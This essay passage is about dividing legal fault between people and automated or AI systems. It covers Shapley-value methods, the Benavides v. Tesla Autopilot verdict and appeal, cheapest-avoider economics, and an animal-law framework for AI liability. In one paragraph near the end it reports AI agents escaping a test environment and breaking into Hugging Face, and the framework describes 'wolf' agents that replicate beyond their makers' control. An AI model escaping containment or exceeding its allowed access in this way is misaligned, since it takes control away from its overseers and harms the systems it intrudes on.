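Stelios Triantafyllou and colleagues used Shapley values in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2025). In one test, they simulated an AI treating sepsis alongside a clinician who could override it. Their method separates the effect an action has through other parties' later decisions from the effect it has through the patient's condition. This improves on treating each failure as independent, because a bad recommendation from an AI does much of its damage by changing what people do next. But the clinician was simulated too, and the method needs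 a model of how everyone would have behaved if things had gone differently, which a laboratory seldom has for its night operator.

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes calculating shares of responsibility from an agent's records. This proposal has the same difficulty, because the records show what people did but not what they would have done.

### How a jury divided the fault in Benavides v. Tesla

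Courts have long divided fault without this mathematics. Under comparative fault, a jury assigns each party a percentage of responsibility for the harm and need not explain how it reached the figures. *Benavides v. Tesla* is one of the most prominent cases to divide fault between a driver and the maker of an automated system.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. McGee had pressed the accelerator, taking the car to 62 mph, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

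The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), by Judge Beth Bloom, set out the evidence before the trial. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not sound an alert or brake. McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet if he had been looking. In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had shut itself off 23 times because he was not paying attention. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and carried on. Tesla's data recorded all of this, but the company did not significantly restrict his use of the system. The owner's manual said that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the car let him use it on this road.

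Much of the argument concerned the but-for test. Tesla said that nobody could know whether McGee would have reached for his phone in an ordinary car, and the plaintiffs' own experts conceded that he might have. Other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. Judge Bloom ruled that the experts did not need to be certain. One of them argued that McGee would probably have been paying attention if Tesla had locked him out of Autopilot for a week after each shut-off, or had disabled it on unsuitable roads. The judge let the jury hear this and noted that Tesla had since introduced week-long suspensions. She excluded the same expert's opinions on driver training and unfinished software because he had not explained how either led to the crash.

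In August 2025, the jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million, and ordered Tesla alone to pay another $200 million in punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

If the crash required both McGee's inattention and Tesla's design, each would have a Shapley share of one half. The jury assigned Tesla a third of the fault, which suggests that it also considered factors the formula omits, such as McGee's duty to watch the road. It still held Tesla partly responsible, even though the company's staff were far from the car and could not have intervened in the final seconds.

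#### The appeal

Tesla asked the court to overturn the verdict the same month. Fortune (2025) reported that other carmakers were following the case because they feared juries would blame them even when drivers acted recklessly. In October, according to Electrek, the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an outside researcher later retrieved it. The judge's decision to uphold the verdict became public in February 2026. Insurance Journal (2026) quoted her finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict.

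Tesla then appealed to the regional federal appeals court, where several groups filed briefs supporting it in July. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free enterprise, argued that Florida law does not allow punitive damages against a manufacturer that met industry standards, tried to reduce the risks and was less at fault than somebody else. It has a point that a jury should not punish a company merely for selling a defective product. But a minority share of the fault does not show that the company's conduct was innocent, because a deliberate decision can account for a third of the cause of an accident that was otherwise due to someone else's momentary carelessness.

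The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to reverse the verdict or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times the "net" compensatory damages. If "net" means Tesla's own share, the limit is about $128 million. Three times the victims' whole loss would be about $387 million, well above the $200 million in punitive damages that the jury awarded. The percentages of fault can therefore affect punitive as well as compensatory damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending that summer.

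Few of these disputes reach a jury. In September 2026, Tesla settled a claim over a car on Autopilot that hit a parked fire truck in California in 2023, killing the driver. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* that the judge had already ruled the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading". The terms are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much responsibility the settlement implies.

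#### Percentages within one employer

In Florida, a defendant generally pays only its own percentage of the damages, so a victim may never recover the share owed by a driver who has no money. Some other states let the victim collect the full amount from any one of several defendants.

An injured colleague in the laboratory would usually have less to worry about, because the university, as employer, generally has to pay for harm its staff cause through negligence at work. It would owe much the same whether the operator's share of the blame was a sixth or a half. The division still matters inside the university for discipline and for deciding what to fix. If managers mostly blame the operator, they may retrain the operator and leave the temperature limit unchanged.

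### Making the cheapest avoider pay

Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should often place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Bearing the cost gives that party a reason to prevent the next accident. The aim is to reduce the combined cost of accidents and their prevention, so who deserves blame is secondary.

A related rule comes from Judge Learned Hand, who in 1947 compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*. Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

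*B* < *PL*.

Suppose a fire would cost the university £2 million and, with the wrong limit in place, has a 5 per cent chance of happening in a given year. The expected loss is £100,000 a year. Having a second chemist review the limit costs £500. Repairing the stop costs £3,000, but it only helps if someone is there to press it, and paying a person to watch every run costs another £60,000. Both precautions pass Hand's test, but the review is far cheaper, so the lead is the cheapest avoider. If the review cuts the chance of a fire to 0.1 per cent, the expected loss falls to £2,000, and paying someone to watch every run no longer passes the test.

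These invented figures leave out injuries, which is a serious omission, and depend on the reviewer being nearly always right. Under safety law, the university would be expected to keep an emergency stop working anyway, and a cheap repair that protects against unforeseen mistakes is worth more than calculated here.

Placing the whole cost on one party also weakens everyone else's reason to be careful. An operator who knows that the lead will always pay has less reason to look at the screen. Economists' usual remedy is to reduce or refuse compensation to a careless person, but that works only if that person is the one seeking it. In the laboratory, the university would have to deal with the operator through its own rules.

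In *Benavides*, who was better placed to prevent harm depends on whether we consider one crash or thousands of journeys. No one disputed that in the last five seconds McGee was better placed than Tesla to prevent the collision, and looking up would have been easy. But drivers will keep dropping their phones whatever the law requires, and Tesla could have protected many of them by changing its software once. The car's navigation system could already tell what class of road it was on, so Tesla could have kept Autopilot off roads it was not designed for.

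Business groups warn that verdicts like this will act as an "innovation tax". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the jury punished Tesla for leaving out three technologies that were not standard in 2019: limits on where Autopilot would work, a camera to watch the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. A company might offer no safety features if offering one exposes it to claims that it should have offered three more.

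The argument is strongest for the braking, because a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing and cause a collision behind it. The argument is much weaker for the limits on where Autopilot would work. The plaintiffs' expert identified at least two other manufacturers that had such limits by 2019, although Tesla said those manufacturers' systems were different because they let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Restricting the steering feature to highways would also have prevented only a use that Tesla's own manual advised against.

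### Treating AI systems like animals

Finding the cheapest avoider is of little use if nobody can identify the people behind a system. In *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Farrar (2026) describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to sort AI systems much as medieval English law sorted animals. Their "canine agentic framework" classifies systems by how much risk they pose and whether a person or organisation can be held accountable for them.

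| | Someone is accountable | No one is clearly accountable |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | "Pomeranian": a city's chatbot that advises businesses | "Fox": an open-source model that thousands of developers have copied and changed |
| **High risk** | "Pit bull": a self-driving car, or software that ranks emergency patients | "Wolf": agents that earn money and create more agents after their makers have lost control |

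New York City's chatbot, for example, told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Nobody at City Hall wrote that answer, but under the proposal the city would have to correct it and compensate anyone it harmed. The owner of a system classed as a "pit bull" would face closer regulation as well as liability. For a system classed as a "fox", liability would depend on something like malice or extreme carelessness by its creator.

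The scheme is easy to understand, and it rightly regulates a dangerous system more strictly than a harmless one, even if both have responsible owners. But it treats a self-driving laboratory like a pit bull and the university like its owner, and does not divide responsibility among the people within the university, such as the lead, the operator and the maintenance official.

The boundary between pit bulls and wolves needs a clearer definition. Farrar describes the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 as one version of the wolf scenario. But OpenAI owned those agents, set their objective and ran the test environment they escaped from, so they would be better described as pit bulls that got out. If a system became an ownerless wolf whenever its owner lost control of it, owners would avoid liability for the worst containment failures.

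Under the English Animals Act 1971, the keeper of an animal of a dangerous species is generally liable for the damage it causes, whether or not the keeper was careless. For other animals, liability depends partly on whether the keeper knew about that particular animal's dangerous characteristics. If an animal escapes, its last keeper remains its keeper until someone else takes over. A similar rule for AI would have kept OpenAI answerable throughout the intrusion. It would also prevent a university from denying responsibility for an agent it forgot to switch off at the end of a campaign.
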